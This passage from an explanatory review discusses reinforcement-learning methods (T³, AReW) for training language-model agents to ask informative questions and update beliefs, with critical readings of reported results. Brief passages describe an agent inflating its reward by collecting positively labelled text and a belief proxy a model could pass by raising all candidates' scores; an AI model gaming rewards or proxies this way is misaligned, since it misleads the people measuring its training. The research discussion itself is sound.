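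Their explanation is that each weakness hides the benefit of correcting the other. If an agent ignores the answer to a good question, the question doesn't improve its result, so training doesn't favour such questions. The experiment that replaced the agent's updates with stronger ones supports this half of the explanation. Conversely, if an agent asks poor questions, the answers contain little information, so training can rarely reward good updates.

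Zou and colleagues express this as two limits that apply when both abilities are weak. One training step can raise the information supplied by at most a constant times the current absorbed belief progress. It can raise absorbed progress by at most one constant times the information supplied plus another constant times absorbed progress. For example, if each constant times the step size is 0.01 and both quantities are 0.02, one step can add at most 0.0002 to the information supplied and 0.0004 to absorbed progress. If both quantities were 0.20, the limits would be ten times as high.

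An agent that is bad at both skills can therefore improve only slowly, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it eventually becomes good at them. The limits rise as the agent improves, so it could still improve exponentially. With the constants in the example, getting from 0.02 to 0.20 would take more than 100 steps. The theorem also applies to a separate training step for each skill, whereas in a real network both skills depend on the same weights.

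### Replacing every answer with "Unknown"

After training the agent with reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues repeated the MediQ test in which the patient answers every question with "Unknown". *Belief consistency* describes how closely the agent kept to its initial judgement.

| | Accuracy with real answers | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Belief consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 78.7 |
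| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 92.8 |

Without the patient's answers, the agent's accuracy fell by 10.75 points before training but by only 5.5 points after it. Training raised accuracy by 19.75 points with real answers and by 25 points without them, so the agent didn't need the answers to make gains of this size. It presumably became better at guessing from the patient's first description. Zou and colleagues interpret the rise in consistency as a more "stubborn" way of updating.

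A more favourable interpretation is that the trained agent is right to change its mind less often, because it can diagnose more patients from their first description and has less need for further answers. But it was still wrong in 39% of cases, which left plenty of room for the answers to help. A more decisive test would look only at patients the agent misdiagnosed at first, and measure how often it corrected itself when a stronger updater with the same answers could.

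### Cutting conversations short

Zou and colleagues' 2025 work on belief traps describes another way a final score can mislead training. Many training methods estimate the expected final score after every turn and credit an action with later changes in this estimate. Once an agent is stuck, the rest of the conversation can therefore make its good early questions look bad.

Suppose the estimate equals the agent's truth probability, and a good question raises it from 0.25 to 0.50. The agent then gets stuck for ten turns, during which the estimate falls to 0.10, and a wrong final answer takes it to 0. If all changes count equally, the question's credit is its gain of 0.25 minus the later loss of 0.50, or −0.25, so training makes the agent less likely to ask it again.

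*T³*, short for "Truncating Belief-Trapped Trajectories", ends a training conversation when it shows a sign of stalling, such as several tests in a row that rule out no candidates. If the calculation stops there, the question keeps its credit of +0.25, provided the cut doesn't count as a failure. If the shortened conversation scored 0, the estimate would drop from 0.50 to 0 at once and the credit would again be −0.25.

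Zou and colleagues also prove that the credit for an early action must turn negative if the estimate falls during the stall by more than the number of turns between the action and the stall. That number is at least 1, so an estimate that stays between 0 and 1 cannot meet the condition. Their measurements are better evidence. In failed conversations, the credit for early words drifted downwards during ordinary training, and less so with T³.

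The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on five tasks with three standard algorithms (PPO, GRPO and GSPO). By their count, T³ brought more than marginal gains on 14 of 18 measures, and it reduced token use by up to 34%. The table shows the largest gain for each algorithm, as a percentage of correct final answers.

| Task | Algorithm | Ordinary training | With T³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying hidden circuits | PPO | 61.7 | 77.8 |
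| Guessing a hidden number | GRPO | 61.3 | 91.4 |
| Recommending films | GSPO | 14.7 | 55.7 |

Some of the benefit seems to come from shorter conversations. In the circuit task, ending conversations at random with a 10% chance at each turn raised the score from 61.7 to 69.0, though a 50% chance lowered it to 13.2. Ending them after two turns without progress did no better than the 10% rule (69.2), while waiting for three or four such turns gave 77.8 and 79.3. Detecting a stall therefore added to the benefit only when the rule waited for more than two turns without progress.

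The advantage of T³ also shrank on harder versions of the task. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained with 10 candidate circuits gained 18.5 points from T³ when tested with 10 candidates, but only 4.2 with 30.

### Moving credit between steps

*AReW* ("advantage reweighting") is Zou and colleagues' remedy for self-locking. It keeps conversations at their full length and changes how much credit each step receives, in four stages.

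1. Label each question +1 if the answer brought new evidence and −1 if it didn't.
2. Label each update +1 if the model's score for the correct answer rose and −1 if it fell. Steps without a clear label get 0.
3. Divide +1 equally among the steps labelled +1, and −1 equally among those labelled −1.
4. Multiply these weights by a chosen strength and add them to the ordinary credit.

Suppose a failed conversation has five steps, each with an ordinary credit of −0.20, and the strength is 0.30.

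| Step | Label | Added weight | New credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful question | +1 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Update towards the truth | +1 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Useless question | −1 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Useful question | +1 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Update without a label | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

The added weights sum to zero, so the total credit is still −1.00. Training still discourages the failed conversation as a whole, but the useless question now gets most of the penalty. If all the labels in a conversation are the same, AReW changes nothing.

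A simpler method would reward the agent for every step labelled +1, but the agent could then increase its reward by collecting such labels. Zou and colleagues tested this by changing 30% of the −1 labels in the preference task to +1. With direct rewards, the agent ended up with 5.9 times as much text labelled +1 as −1 and scored 23.3. With AReW, the ratio was 1.6 and the score was 30.7.

The main experiments compared ordinary PPO with two versions of AReW, one that labelled only the questions and one that also labelled the updates, on seven tasks and with two models. Zou and colleagues report notable improvements in 27 of the 28 comparisons, and the remaining score rose by 0.4 points. The table gives the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B on five of the tasks.

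| Task | Ordinary training | Question labels | Question and update labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
| MediQ | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| Device faults, easy version | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 |
| Device faults, hard version | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |

The MediQ result is less impressive than it looks, because the agent reached 61.00 with ordinary reinforcement learning in the "Unknown" test, presumably in a different run or setup. That is almost the same as the best AReW score here.

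### How much noise the labels can contain

AReW's labels are crude and can be wrong. Zou and colleagues prove that, for a small training step, AReW improves the agent's questions more than ordinary training does if more than half the labels are right, counting labels on the most important steps more heavily. They then flipped labels at random.

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
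|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three attributes | 80.3 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Device faults, hard version | 36.0 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 23.3 |

Every score is higher than with ordinary training, which scored 18.3 on preferences and 21.3 on device faults. The researchers conclude that AReW is robust to noise, but the preference scores are hard to reconcile with that. Flipping 10% of the labels halved the score, but flipping 20% did much less harm. At 50%, the labels contain no information, yet the score was still 12 points above ordinary training. These swings suggest that scores vary a lot between training runs. AReW probably helps, since it also helped on the other tasks, but the rise from 18.33 to 80.33 may not be typical even for the preference task.

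A model also can't learn from the update labels how far to move, because a rise of 0.01 in the score for the correct answer gets the same label as a rise of 0.50. With noisy evidence, AReW would even give a label of −1 to the oracle's correct response to a misleading blue chip.

### Better updating or better habits

A trained agent might get better results because it updates its beliefs better, or because it has learned habits that suit the task. Zou and colleagues' measurements are consistent with both explanations. The table gives their proxies for question quality and belief tracking, with ordinary training first and AReW second.

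| Task | Question quality | Belief tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three attributes | 0.049, then 0.834 | −0.005, then 0.014 |
| MediQ | 0.222, then 0.539 | 0.060, then 0.103 |
| Device faults, hard version | 0.250, then 0.370 | 0.130, then 0.790 |

In the preference task, the clearest change was that the agent learned to compare items that each had some advantage over the other, which is useful but requires no belief about the user. Belief tracking improved slightly as measured by the proxy and more clearly by GPT-5's grades, which rose from 0.238 to 0.459. But better questions also get more informative answers, so the agent's beliefs can improve more per turn even if it updates them no better than before.

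Belief tracking seems to have improved most in the device-fault task, but the proxy there checks only the true fault's score, so a model could pass every time by raising the scores of all the candidates. GPT-5's grade rose much less, from 0.495 to 0.636.

AReW can also work without labels for beliefs. In a customer-service test, Zou and colleagues raised the average reward of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from 0.20 to 0.50. In a related version of that test, the labels penalised errors such as invalid tool calls and repeated actions, and rewarded progress on the task. Higher scores after this kind of training are therefore not evidence of better belief updating.

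Sun and colleagues separated the two possibilities more directly. They trained Qwen3 8B to estimate probabilities and make decisions from weather reports, clinical notes and tables of past cases, all generated so that the correct probability was known. They rewarded one version of the model for decisions with a low expected penalty. Its decisions improved in all three tasks, but its belief loss, the extra penalty from acting on its stated probabilities, fell only slightly. The training helped much less when the model had to state a probability before deciding. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the decision.

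Another version earned a reward for accurate probabilities. Its belief loss fell, but its decisions improved much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding probabilities in half the training examples and decisions in the other half improved both, whether or not the model could see its stated probability when it decided.

Bayesian teaching produced similar mismatches between the preferences models reported and the flights they recommended. Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate the user's preferences, then applied the oracle's rule for choosing flights to those ratings. Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B's direct recommendations from 37% to 68%, but the accuracy of recommendations derived from its ratings rose only from 34% to 36%. The researchers also trained a version of Gemma to report the oracle's most probable set of preferences instead of recommending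 flights. Recommendations derived from its reports were right 79% of the time, but its direct recommendations were right only 55% of the time.

Tsvilodub and colleagues report the same overall pattern for Qwen and Llama as for Gemma, so Qwen may have learned better beliefs that it uses but can't express in ratings. Measuring only stated beliefs or only choices can miss an improvement, so it is safer to measure both.

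To measure updating separately from evidence gathering, researchers could give the model the same saved questions and answers before and after training and compare it each time with a passive oracle. Qiu and colleagues came close to this by choosing sets of flights that varied in how much information they gave the oracle about the user's preferences. They then measured how much each set raised the log probability that Gemma and the oracle assigned to the user's true preferences. Before Bayesian teaching, Gemma's gains were only weakly related to the oracle's. After it, Gemma's gains rose with the oracle's but levelled off for the most informative sets, while the oracle's continued to grow.

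Changing how the evidence is generated, and telling the model about the change, would also help. Suppose a model has trained on bags with a 70:30 mix and has learned to add 0.847 to its log odds for every red chip. If the experimenter announces that the new bags have a 60:40 mix, the model should add only 0.405. After red, red, blue, red, a model that can apply Bayes' rule should give bag A a probability of 0.69, while one that has only learned to add 0.847 will still answer 0.845.
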